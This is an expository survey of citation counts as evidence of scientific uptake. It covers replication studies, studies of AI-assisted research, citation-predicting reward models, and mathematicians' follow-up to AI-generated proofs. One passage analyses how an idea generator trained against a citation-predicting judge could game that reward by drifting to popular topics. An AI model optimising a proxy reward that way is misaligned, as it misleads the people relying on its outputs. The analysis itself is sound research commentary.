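Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers that three replication projects had tested in psychology, economics and the social sciences. They counted a replication as successful if it found an effect in the original direction with a p-value of 0.05 or below. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Experts had bet beforehand on whether the papers would replicate, and the papers they doubted also tended to have more citations.

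Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals apply lower standards to more interesting findings, but acknowledge that they can't test this with their data. The pattern could also arise without leniency, because surprising results are more likely both to be flukes and to attract attention.

In a blog post, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman noted that a press release about the finding had turned 153 *more* citations into "153 times more". In the same post, Carol Ting objects to using a single threshold to sort papers into replicable and nonreplicable. A replication of a true effect can miss p = 0.05 by chance, so one failed replication doesn't prove a finding false.

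Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, challenged the finding that papers which fail to replicate have more citations. The original analysis used Poisson regression, a method for counts that assumes their variance equals their mean, but in these data the mean was 438 citations and the variance 504,639. Raff also found 139 papers in the shared data instead of 80. None of six reanalyses of the larger set supported the original finding. Using a more elaborate model, which treated fields separately and followed citations year by year, Raff found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science, but found that replicable papers had more citations in medicine and machine learning.

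Serra-Garcia and Gneezy helped Raff look for the missing selection rule. Their article restricts the analysis to papers on which experts had placed bets, which is a likelier explanation than the exclusion of papers whose original results were not statistically significant, since that removed only 16 papers. Their main regression also used robust standard errors, which remain valid when the variance is larger than the mean, so the objection about variance is weaker than it looks. Raff does show that the citation gap depends on which papers are in the sample. *Revised: Are studies that replicate cited more?* (2019), an earlier post on Ruben Arslan's blog, analysed 99 papers and found no relationship between replication and citations.

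The safest conclusion for psychology and economics is that citations don't reliably distinguish findings that replicate from those that don't. This is less dramatic than the original headline, but it is still a serious problem for using citations as a test of quality.

Researchers do not respond quickly when a replication fails. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in citation trends after the failures became public. In a sample of later papers that cited the failed findings, only 12% of the citations acknowledged the failure. But Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied a larger sample of 228 papers over a longer period and estimated that a published failure reduced citations by an average of 14% over 14 years. The reduction grew with time, but the papers still received most of the citations they would have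 received without the failure.

Results from more computational fields, including Raff's finding for machine learning, are more encouraging. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that reproducible models from 2013 to 2020 had an average of 3.4 more citations than non-reproducible ones, or about 30% more. One possible reason is that researchers in these fields often have to run an earlier model before they can build on it, so they notice if it doesn't work. A psychologist, by contrast, can cite a striking experiment without repeating it. If this is right, citations are more trustworthy in fields where researchers usually use the results they cite.

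### Passing mentions and real dependence

A citation count treats follow-up work and passing mentions alike. A theorem gains one citation whether a paper lists it among ten recent advances or depends on it for the main proof. Thelwall and colleagues note that researchers may cite a paper to give background, refute it or show an improvement on it, without necessarily drawing on it. Researchers also tend to cite friends, editors and scholars they know.

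One way to tell which citations reflect real influence is to ask authors how much each work they cited influenced them. However, authors may forget where an idea came from, or may prefer not to admit that a work they cited had little influence. Influence also differs from value, since a false finding can mislead a researcher for years.

Asking authors about every reference would be impractical, so researchers have trained software to estimate a citation's role from the text. People label a sample of citations by hand, and the software learns which features go with each label, such as how often the paper mentions the cited work, in which sections, and in what words. For example, "We extend the method of" suggests that the paper builds on the cited work, while a string of six references after a general remark suggests background. Some classifiers sort citations by purpose, such as giving background,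 using a method, or comparing results. Others try to judge directly how important the cited work is to the paper.

If few citations reflect real dependence, even a fairly accurate classifier will produce many false positives. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 citations reflect real dependence, and that a classifier finds 80 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. It would flag 125 citations, and 45 of those, more than a third, would be passing mentions. That would still be a large improvement on counting all 1,000.

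Mathematics is likely to be a hard case for software that classifies citations. A mathematician can rely completely on a lemma but cite it only once, in a few words, and a program that counts repetitions would classify that as a passing mention. The software also can't determine whether the citing author had an alternative. A paper may use one theorem when three others would have worked equally well.

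Formal proofs avoid part of the problem, because software can trace exactly which earlier theorems a proof uses. That record contains no courtesy citations and doesn't miss sources the author forgot to cite. But it includes every trivial step, which is why the fact that a thing equals itself ranks so high in Mathlib. It also covers only the author's proof, and there may be another proof that doesn't need the earlier result.

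## Citation statistics for AI-assisted papers and AI-generated ideas

Few researchers write formal proofs, so large studies of AI in science still rely on citations. Most of these studies cover AI-assisted papers, which human authors wrote using AI as a method or a writing aid. An idea that an AI system has just proposed has no citations yet, so researchers have either used the citation counts of similar human papers or trained software to predict how many citations the idea would attract.

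### More citations, less interaction

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to detect AI use from a paper's title and abstract. The model identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) as using AI, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a test sample.

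Scientists who used AI received 4.84 times as many citations a year as those who did not, but they also published 3.02 times as many papers, which works out to about 1.6 times as many citations per paper. A direct comparison of papers shows a slightly larger advantage, with AI papers receiving about twice as many citations a year as other papers. That figure is the relevant one for judging single results, but it averages over very unequal papers, since the top 22% of AI papers received 80% of the citations.

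Hao and colleagues also measured "follow-on engagement", which is how often the papers that cite a given work cite one another. If *n* papers cite the work, they form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and in each pair the later paper could cite the earlier one. If it does so in *k* of the pairs, then

engagement = 2k / (n(n − 1))

Engagement is the share of pairs of papers citing the same work in which one paper cites the other. Ten citing papers form 45 pairs, so if nine of those pairs contain a citation, engagement is 20%. AI papers attract more citations than other papers, but engagement around them was 22% lower. Hao and colleagues compare this pattern to a star, with many papers attached to one popular work and few links between them. They suggest that AI is automating established fields instead of opening new ones, because new fields usually develop dense links between papers.

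The formula itself may account for some of the drop. Suppose each citing paper cites two of the others on average. With 20 citing papers, there are 40 citations among 190 pairs, so engagement is 21%. With 40 citing papers, there are 80 citations among 780 pairs, so engagement falls to 10%, although each author interacts with the others as much as before. AI papers have more citations, so they would tend to score lower for this reason alone, and the definition does not correct for it.

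Low engagement can also have a harmless cause. A geologist and a cardiologist can both use the same image-recognition method without having any reason to cite each other. One of Hao and colleagues' results fits this explanation. They used a text-embedding model, which assigns each text coordinates so that texts on similar subjects lie close together, and found that the papers citing an AI paper were spread over a region about 3.5% wider than the papers citing other work.

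As a group, AI papers covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues also see signs of duplicated effort. They examined 590 million pairs of papers that cite a common source, and found that the most similar pairs in which neither paper cited the other were much more alike than the most similar pairs in which one did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because pairs without a citation outnumbered the others by more than ten to one, and the most similar pairs in a larger group tend to be more alike anyway.

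### Novelty and longer citation windows

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, studied 1.13 million papers from 2004 to 2024, about 62% of which used AI. They separated papers that apply an existing AI model as a tool from papers that adapt a model to a problem in their field. They measured novelty by whether a paper cites an unusual combination of journals and by whether it introduces a phrase that at least one later paper reuses. That reuse is itself a small sign of uptake.

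The table shows how many percentage points more likely AI papers were than papers without AI to reach each outcome, after adjusting for field, year, number of authors and similar features.

| Outcome | All AI papers | AI as a tool | Adapted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for unusual journal combinations | +16.1 | +19.1 | +12.0 |
| New phrase that a later paper reuses | +5.0 | +2.3 | +10.2 |
| Top 10% by citations, three years | +8.9 | +7.5 | +12.0 |
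| Top 10% by citations, ten years | +9.6 | +8.7 | +11.6 |

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that papers with unusual journal combinations do badly in early citation counts, but AI papers had many such combinations and were already ahead after three years. Interest in AI may make up for the usual penalty, or the combinations may not be very novel. Ding and colleagues point out that a paper applying computer vision to cell biology has to cite both literatures, whether or not it contains a new idea. The results for tool papers fit the second explanation, because they had the most unusual combinations but were the least likely of the AI papers to introduce a lasting phrase.

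The size of the citation advantage depends heavily on the adjustments. Before any adjustment, 32.2% of AI papers and 28.3% of the others were among the most cited 10% of their field and year after three years, a gap of 3.9 points compared with 8.9 after adjustment. (Both shares exceed 10% because the sample contains an unusually large number of highly cited papers.) The adjustment reverses the result for new phrases, which 20.6% of AI papers introduced before adjustment, compared with 22.4% of the others. The ten-year figure also includes papers that are less than ten years old, so it is a weaker measure of lasting influence than its name suggests.

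### Writing with language models

Neither of these studies can detect an author who used AI only for writing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, looked for such authors in about 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). The preprints came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and dated from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers compared the words in each abstract with those typical of human abstracts and of abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5.

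Authors' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN after their first preprint with signs of language model use, relative to similar authors without such signs. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because authors count as language model users only once they post a preprint with these signs, and they are more likely to post one during a productive period.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that, among preprints without signs of language model use, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among preprints with such signs, more complex prose was associated with a lower chance of publication. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Complex, polished prose used to take effort, so it was some evidence of the care behind a paper. It now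 provides little such evidence because language models can produce it with almost no effort from the writer.

Publication reflects reviewers' judgement and doesn't show uptake, and the preprints in this comparison had at most 18 months to be accepted. The study also found that after adopting a language model, authors cited works that were about 0.4 years younger on average and had slightly fewer citations. At least up to mid-2024, language models do not seem to have shifted authors' citations towards the most famous papers.

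### Why these figures say little about AI-generated results

None of the three studies identifies papers whose main result came from an AI system. Principal component analysis, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901, is among the most common "AI" methods in Hao and colleagues' data, so a biologist who used it in 1995 could count as an AI-using scientist. Even in the more recent papers, human authors normally chose the question and decided that the answer was worth publishing. A company that releases hundreds of machine proofs in a day largely skips deciding whether each one is worth publishing, so its output may include far more results that nobody wants.

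Authors also chose whether to use AI. Groups with more data, money or skill may be more likely to use it and would probably attract more citations even without it. Hao and colleagues found that the citation advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which rules out some of these explanations. They also found that AI use was concentrated in data-rich areas, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

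Some papers may attract readers simply by mentioning AI, and this is hard to rule out. In *Translating AI into scientific impact*, Tan, Chen and Bu (2026) examined papers outside computer science that cite AI research. These papers generally had more citations after five years, but the advantage varied by field and author. Senior researchers gained more from citing any AI work at all, while junior researchers gained more from citing a lot of it. Tan and colleagues suggest that an AI reference partly signals that a well-known scientist is keeping up with the times. If so, some of the extra citations are a response to that signal rather than to the paper's results. Senior scientists might also be better at choosing where a little AI will help, and citation data can't separate the two explanations.

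Tan and colleagues also found that papers from leading AI institutions are more often cited without the earlier work they build on. Later authors cite the paper that applied an AI method and leave out the paper that introduced it, so measuring uptake by citation counts can credit the wrong result.

### Borrowing citations from similar papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tried to estimate the impact of AI-generated ideas. They gave five language models sets of five related papers from 155 research areas in 12 fields and asked for a new research idea each time. Each model was used with five procedures. The simplest was a single request, and the others put the model through rounds of searching, criticism and revision. This produced 219,655 usable ideas.

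Nobody had carried out these ideas, so Tang and Yang scored each one by the company it keeps:

1. They gave every human paper a score by taking the logarithm of one plus its citations and subtracting the average for papers from the same area and year. A score of zero is therefore average.
2. They used a text-embedding model to place the ideas and the human papers in the same space.
3. For each idea, they found the 20 nearest human papers in its area, using only papers published no later than the year of the starting papers.
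4. The idea's score is the average score of those 20 papers.

The AI ideas averaged 0.387, while the comparison group, human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers, averaged 0.492. Both groups scored above average for their areas. Tang and Yang describe the AI average as 21.3% lower, but a percentage means little on a scale where zero is average. If the logarithms are natural, the gap corresponds to about 11% more citations for the human papers.

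The method's main weakness is that it scores an idea's neighbourhood rather than the idea itself, so a strong proposal and a weak one on the same subject would get nearly the same score. Tang and Yang tested the method on 16,500 human papers with known citations and found a correlation of only 0.155 between a paper's neighbourhood score and its own score. At that correlation, if two papers were picked at random, the one with the higher neighbourhood score would be the more cited only about 55% of the time.

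Averaging over thousands of ideas removes much of the random error, as it does for university departments, so a low correlation doesn't by itself invalidate a comparison between groups. But averaging would not remove an error that affects one group more than the other, and this comparison may contain such an error. According to the main text, the human figure comes from the human papers' own citations, but according to the definition in the supplement, it comes from their neighbours' citations. If the main text is right, the comparison is unfair to the AI ideas, because only their scores would have been averaged over 20 neighbours, which pulls scores towards zero.

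The pooled figure of 0.387 is puzzling too, because it is lower than the averages for all five procedures, which range from 0.411 to 0.427. An overall average should fall within that range. The gaps for the separate procedures, 0.065 to 0.081, are also smaller than the headline gap of 0.105.

The choice of model also matters. Four of the five models were fairly small, with freely available weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Hermes-4-14B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-35B), and all four scored below the human papers. OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4 scored 0.472 against 0.464 for the human papers, a difference well within the margin of error. Tang and Yang could afford only 2,400 runs with GPT-5.4, about 1% of the total, all starting from papers published in 2022. GPT-5.4 may also have learned from its training data how research developed after 2022. Still, the most natural reading is that small models propose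 ideas in slightly less cited areas, and that the study gives no evidence that stronger models do. Mathematics was the only one of the 12 fields without a clear gap between AI ideas and human papers.

Other results from the study don't depend on citations. The AI ideas stayed closer to their starting papers than later human research did. Only 10.5% included a research question that was absent from those papers, although 90.4% introduced a new method. GPT-5.4's ideas were also less varied than human papers. An idea can apparently be in a well-cited area and still differ only slightly from existing work.

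### Predicting citations from the text

Some software tries to predict a paper's future citations from its content. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, compared two possible targets for such software, citation counts and reviewers' scores, and found that they were only weakly correlated. The correlation was 0.193 across 15,002 accepted papers from machine learning venues and about 0.1 for recent years of the NeurIPS conference. Hoepner and colleagues suggest that the popularity of a paper's subfield may obscure the relationship, but when they separated one year's ICLR papers by subfield, the correlation rose in some subfields and vanished in others.

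Hoepner and colleagues then trained a simple model on papers in computational linguistics to pick which of two papers had more citations per month. It was right 66.5% of the time when given their titles and abstracts and 61.5% of the time when given only their hypotheses, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that citations are a more workable target than review scores, partly because citation data are much easier to collect in bulk. That is a good practical reason, but a quantity can be easy to predict without measuring quality well. A hypothesis reveals a paper's topic but very little about how well the research turned out, so much of the model's success with hypotheses may come from recognising popular topics.

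Time-split tests compare generated ideas with what researchers did next. *HindSight* (2026) asks a language model for ideas based on literature from before June 2023, then searches the following 30 months for papers that resemble them. A match shows that the model anticipated a direction researchers took, but it doesn't show uptake, because the researchers never saw the idea. Obvious ideas will also probably match more papers than original ones, and an excellent idea that nobody else has had would match none.

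*HindSight* may also have a leak. The period its model is supposed to anticipate begins in June 2023, but the model, Llama-3.3-70B, has training data that run to December 2023, so it may have been trained on papers from the first six months of that period. The paper wrongly presents those six months as a safety margin against leaks.

An earlier benchmark, *AI Idea Bench 2025* (2025), likewise compares ideas with papers from before and after a cutoff date, and measures influence by the later papers' citations. It rates an idea's feasibility by the average influence of papers on related concepts, so the feasibility score rises when the subject becomes more popular, even if the idea is no easier to carry out.

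### Rewarding predicted citations

Developers can use citation predictions to train systems that generate ideas. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents two models built for this purpose. The first, Scientific Judge, takes the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which has more citations. It learned from 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, in which one paper had clearly more citations. The second, Scientific Thinker, takes a paper and proposes follow-up research, and its training reward depends on Scientific Judge's output.

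The larger version of the judge was right about 82.7% of pairs in the main test, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training. These figures are much higher than the 66.5% that Hoepner and colleagues reported, but pairs with a large difference in citations are easier to judge. The judge did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training period. But those papers had very little time to collect citations, so this test is weak evidence of how well the judge predicts the long-term impact that Tong and colleagues want to capture.

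Tong and colleagues begin their case for using citations with David Hume, who held that the shared verdict of qualified judges can serve as a standard of taste. They regard citations as such a verdict from a research community. Many researchers contribute to it over a long period, so it doesn't depend on the preferences of a few people whom a company pays to rate ideas. Huge quantities of citation data already exist. They also argue that good scientific judgement is scarce, because even experienced researchers know only a few areas well, and that software that learned it could speed up discovery. Comparing papers from the same field and year removes some of the best-known distortions in citation counts.

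This is a reasonable case for citations over ratings from a handful of people. But Hume's judges have examined the work before giving a verdict, whereas many citations are passing mentions. There is also a difference between using citations to study papers and using them as a reward. A reward of this kind could favour fashionable topics in four steps:

1. Within one field and year, papers on popular topics tend to collect more citations, so the winning papers in the training pairs come disproportionately from popular topics.
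2. The judge sees only titles and abstracts. These show the topic plainly but give little sign of whether the work is sound or deep, so the judge learns to rely on the topic.
3. The generator writes several ideas in response to the same paper. The judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.
4. Training makes the generator more likely to produce ideas like the winners. Over many rounds, it moves towards whatever topics and wording the judge associates with citations.

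Suppose, for illustration, that strong ideas attract twice as many citations as weak ones, and that a popular topic attracts three times as many as a quiet one:

| | Weak idea | Strong idea |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet topic | 10 | 20 |
| Popular topic | 30 | 60 |

A judge that predicted these citation counts perfectly would still score the weak idea on the popular topic above the strong idea on the less popular one. The generator could triple its expected citations by switching topics, which is much easier than producing a better idea. If the judge could not tell strong ideas from weak ones, the reward would depend only on the topic. This would be an example of Goodhart's law even if nobody tried to cheat.

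It is unclear how much this happens in practice. All the ideas in a group respond to the same paper, which limits how far they can stray from its topic, though the generator can still add a fashionable method. But Tong and colleagues print a sample of the judge's reasoning that considers the topic's relevance and "citation momentum" as well as the likely durability of the contribution. Their evidence that the trained generator produces better ideas also consists of judgements about proposals. Citations to finished research would be a much stronger test.

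*FAME* (2026) scores an idea by how well it fits the direction its field is already moving. In tests on 3,200 papers, this predicted impact better than asking language models directly. The method is sensible for forecasting citations over the next few years. Used as a reward, it would penalize work that is ahead of its field, such as Erdős and Rényi's papers on random networks, which came four decades before network science.

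*ReviewGuard* (2026) applies citation prediction to peer review, aiming to make AI-assisted reviews agree better with papers' later citations. One of its measures, the "rescue rate", is the share of papers in the most cited quarter that the system rates at least 7 out of 10. A system that gave every paper a 7 would score 100%, so the measure is useful only alongside others that penalise undeserved high ratings.

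Comparing ideas that serve the same purpose partly corrects for fashion. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) criticises earlier training data for pairing arbitrary papers, which lets a model pick winners by surface cues. It groups ideas from computer science papers by research goal and gives each idea a graded citation label, adjusted for publication year. When all the candidates address the same goal, that goal's popularity gives none of them an advantage. A fashionable method, or a famous author or institution behind the original paper, could still give an idea an advantage, because the label includes the citations these attracted as well as those due to the idea itself.

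## What mathematicians did with AI-generated proofs

Predicted citations are a stand-in for what people do with a result, and evidence of what mathematicians have actually done with AI-generated proofs is beginning to accumulate. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture in plane geometry. By the end of July mathematicians had simplified the proof, sharpened it and tried its central idea on different problems. In October the company released 722 papers, far more than anyone could study in that way.

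### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives the history. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid has slightly more than *n* such pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the count is at most n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The best upper bound, from 1984, is about n^(4/3). Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and later $500.

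OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture. For some fixed ε > 0, there are sets of n points, with n arbitrarily large, that have at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances.

Terence Tao compares the old and new constructions in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole. Take *t* different primes of size about *T*, each leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4, and multiply them to get *m*. Each prime splits into a pair of conjugate factors in the Gaussian integers. Choosing one factor from each pair gives about 2^t grid points at distance √m from the origin. A grid large enough to hold them has about *n* = T^t points, and a typical point has about 2^t others at distance √m. If the grid is shrunk until √m becomes one unit, then

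unit distances ≈ n · 2^t = n^(1 + log 2 / log T)

The primes must all be different, so a larger grid needs larger primes. The extra exponent, log 2 / log *T*, is 0.15 when *T* is 100 and 0.05 when *T* is a million, and it approaches zero as *T* grows.

OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and instead enlarged the number system beyond the Gaussian integers, which have degree 2. In a suitable system of degree *D*, the same primes give about 2^(Dt/2) choices, and *n* is about T^(Dt/2). The extra exponent is still roughly log 2 / log T, but *T* can stay the same while *D* grows. However, factorisation is no longer unique in these larger systems, which removes some of the choices. The model limited the loss by using towers of number systems based on 1960s work by Golod and Shafarevich. The remaining exponent is much smaller than this rough calculation suggests, but it doesn't shrink to zero.

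### From one counterexample to other problems

The model produced the proof in a single attempt, and people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Alon and eight other mathematicians rewrote the proof in a few pages. The original used several primes, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed that one was enough. Their version gives an explicit ε of about 6 × 10^−38. This settles the conjecture, but the factor n^ε doesn't reach 2 until *n* is around 2 to the power 1.6 × 10^37.

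*An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised ε to 0.014. With that value, n^ε reaches 2 when *n* is about 2^71. Sawin credits the basic strategy to OpenAI's team and makes nearly every step more efficient, for example by weakening the condition on how primes must split. The paper is follow-up work in the strict sense, because its proof would fail without the earlier argument.

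About a week after OpenAI's announcement, *The Sum-Product Conjecture Is False for Real Numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) disproved a different conjecture. It concerns how many different sums and products can be formed from pairs of elements in a finite set *A* of numbers. The numbers 1 to 100 have only 199 different sums but thousands of different products, while powers of 2 have few products and many sums. The conjecture says that for any large set, at least one of the two counts must be close to |A|², the maximum possible up to a constant factor. The paper constructs arbitrarily large sets of real numbers for which both counts are at most |A|^(2 − c), for a fixed *c* > 0. The conjecture may still be true for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most.

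Bloom and colleagues say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to revisit the idea of disproving the conjecture with number fields of large degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested one lemma that replaced a harder result with a short elementary argument. They describe the rest of the proof as almost entirely human, and they wrote the whole text themselves.

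Their proof doesn't use the unit distance theorem, so the paper isn't follow-up work in the strict sense. The proof needs towers that go back to Jacques Martinet's work in the 1970s, and it requires much less number theory than OpenAI's argument. But they might not have tried it without the AI result, which showed that an approach they had considered before was worth another try. A record of logical dependence, such as the one a formal proof library keeps, wouldn't show this kind of influence.

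On 31 May Bloom explained both constructions in a blog post, *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (2026). In June attention moved to increasing Sawin's ε, which depends on a choice of primes, whole-number weights and one further parameter. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, searched for better choices with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines its best candidates. A run of under ten minutes on ordinary hardware raised ε to 0.0152. Emmerich, who is not a specialist in algebraic number theory, also lists larger values that others reported that month, including some above 0.036, and warns that a few may rest on different constraints. These papers depend completely on Sawin's formula, a stronger logical dependence than the sum-product paper's, but they are weaker evidence of the proof's value because small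 improvements took little effort once the formula existed.

Tao's post followed on 3 July and gave 0.0358 as the best known ε. It also described a weaker construction, found with help from Anthropic's model Mythos, that avoids the most advanced number theory. Tao thinks that people or AI systems could easily have found this construction first and then refined it into OpenAI's. He used AI tools to produce initial summaries of the arguments and to explain basic algebraic number theory. A project on Reservoir, a site for Lean packages, contains a formal proof of another weaker but more elementary version, by Levent Alpöge.

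Later in July, *The Sharp Exponent for the Minimal Distance Problem* (Pohoata, 2026) settled a problem about *n* points in a square, each with its own line through it. The problem is how far every point can be kept from the other points' lines. The best possible distance is roughly n^(−2/3), and the best earlier construction reached about n^(−0.81). Pohoata had planned to reach n^(−4/5) by moving a known construction into a number field of high degree, and credits GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive idea that improved the exponent to −2/3.

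The construction needs a large set of numbers in which no two differ by a square. GPT-5.6 Pro proposed the numbers whose trace, the sum of all their conjugates, is zero. In the fields Pohoata uses, every conjugate is real, so a nonzero square has a positive trace. The difference of two trace-zero numbers has trace zero, so it can't be a nonzero square. The proof fixes the degree of the field before the set of points grows, and it needs no tower of fields. Pohoata remarks that the unit distance and sum-product proofs use such fields very differently, so this proof is less closely related to OpenAI's than those in any of the earlier papers.

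### What the nine mathematicians expected

The digest includes a personal reflection from each author. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answered with a "moderated yes". He thought it showed that number theory was much more useful for such questions than people had suspected. But it didn't introduce the new geometric tools that proving the conjecture true would probably have required. Bloom expected number theorists to look closely at other open problems in discrete geometry over the coming months.

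The first part of that answer has held up well. The sum-product paper appeared within days, and Pohoata lists a further application to the Elekes–Rónyai problem. Tao also uses Pohoata's term "vertical amplification" for constructions that raise the degree of the number field. Bloom's reservation has held up too. The upper bound is still n^(4/3), which Tao explains is hard to improve because it is the true answer when a parabola replaces the unit circle. Any better bound must therefore use some property of circles that parabolas lack, and the new constructions don't supply one.

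In a more specific reflection, Sawin considered two close relatives of the problem, the smallest number of distinct distances among *n* points and unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles to both. In the unit distance problem, each suitable prime can multiply the count by 2 or more, but in the distinct distances problem, a prime *p* contributes a factor of only about 1 + 1/p, too little to make up for the losses elsewhere. None of the follow-ups described here solves either problem. Mathematicians instead applied the method to sums and products, which seem less related to distances but allow a larger gain.

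Timothy Gowers tried to measure the AI proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. He suggested that a short list would get an expert much of the way: look for a counterexample, generalise the grid, then let the degree of the number field grow while the primes stay small. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on distinct distances would have needed a much longer list, because it introduced unexpected tools, which mathematicians later used to solve many other problems. Helping to solve many other problems is a demanding standard for uptake, and two months of follow-ups are too few to tell whether the AI proof will meet it.

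A short list of hints also makes a proof easy to absorb. Victor Wang noted that checking went smoothly because the argument fitted into a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Some of the rapid uptake is therefore due to the proof's brevity, which many AI-generated proofs lack.

Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same experts, given the same amount of time, would have found the counterexample if somebody had asked them to look for one, though nobody had a reason to ask. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly tried to build a counterexample and failed, warned against calling a proof obvious once it is finished. Both could be right, and even on Wood's view the result was valuable because experts learned from it where a few weeks of work would be productive. Bloom and colleagues used it that way.

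Daniel Litt called it the first autonomously produced AI result that was exciting in itself. Gowers and Tsimerman would both have recommended it for a leading journal. These judgements were available immediately, weeks before citation counts could have been very informative.

### Early readers and missing citations

The early uptake was not independent of the release. OpenAI asked Litt to check the proof, and Gowers heard about it from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck before he and the other authors received an email. Bloom and Sawin therefore studied the argument as part of the group that digested it before they co-wrote the sum-product paper.

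| Work | Date | Main debt to the AI proof | Authors shared with the digest | What it cites for the counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawin | May | The whole strategy | Sole author | OpenAI's manuscript and the digest |
| Bloom and colleagues | May | The idea of using fields of large degree | Two of four | The digest |
| Emmerich | June | Sawin's formula | None | OpenAI's announcement and the digest |
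| Pohoata | July | High-degree fields, used differently | None | The digest |

The May papers still have some value as evidence, because Bloom and Sawin were not OpenAI employees and checking a proof did not oblige them to work on its consequences. But the speed of their work shows how fast a result can spread when its producer brings it to the right experts. Papers by people outside that group came weeks later. The problem was also exceptionally famous. Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems in April, so plenty of mathematicians were ready to care about the answer.

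The last column shows that all four papers cite the digest, but only Sawin's cites OpenAI's manuscript. A citation count for the manuscript alone would therefore miss three of the four, including the sum-product paper, which is probably the most important. Tan, Chen and Bu found a similar pattern in AI-assisted science.

Readers have good reasons to prefer the digest, which is shorter and explains the earlier literature, and its authors deserve part of the credit. Counting every paper that cites either document, with Sawin's counted only once, gives four. As the literature grows, however, that total will also include papers that cite the digest only for its opinions about AI, and somebody will have to read the citing papers to identify them.

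Earlier human work can also go uncredited. The digest traces the proof's key ideas to papers by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, Golod and Shafarevich, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Wood complained that OpenAI's manuscript did not properly reference closely related work. Readers may assume that a human author who omits a source didn't know it, but a language model has probably seen most of the literature in training. If later authors cite only AI-generated papers that leave out such sources, the human work will look less influential than it was.

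### 722 papers at once

The release of 6 October 2026 was much larger. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the resulting manuscripts fall into 372 families of related papers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average. There were too many manuscripts, some of them 170 pages or longer, to assemble nine experts for each.

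The release contained a proof that two large *n*-by-*n* matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, down from about n^2.37. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) reports that outside researchers responded early on by re-proving this. A re-proof takes effort and shows that people outside OpenAI understand why the theorem is true, but it is weaker evidence that the theorem is significant, because it arrives at the same theorem rather than a new one. OpenAI itself took the next major step, a proof that no method can do better than n^2.25.

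Ying Xie's catalogue, *What the Machine Invented*, was an attempt to help others reuse the release. An AI system read one family at a time and picked out up to three lemmas, constructions or proof techniques that might be useful elsewhere. It then looked for earlier versions of each in the literature, though it didn't run a new search every time. The catalogue covers 38 families, chosen because their problems were prominent, and its verdicts on novelty are provisional. An AI did much of the reading, so an entry doesn't show that a mathematician has absorbed the idea.

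Xie also reports one case of reuse. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its depth is the number of layers. One OpenAI paper proves that a certain problem requires very large circuits of depth three. Xie took a lemma from that proof and combined it with known techniques to obtain a lower bound on circuit size for every fixed depth *D* ≥ 3. At input length *n*, the number of gates is at least

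2^(Ω((n log n / log log n)^(1/(D − 1))))

where Ω hides a constant that depends on *D*. This is a new theorem that uses an AI-generated lemma, which makes it a clearer example of follow-up work than most citations. It is still a single example, from somebody who set out to find one, and Xie has left the proof to a separate paper.

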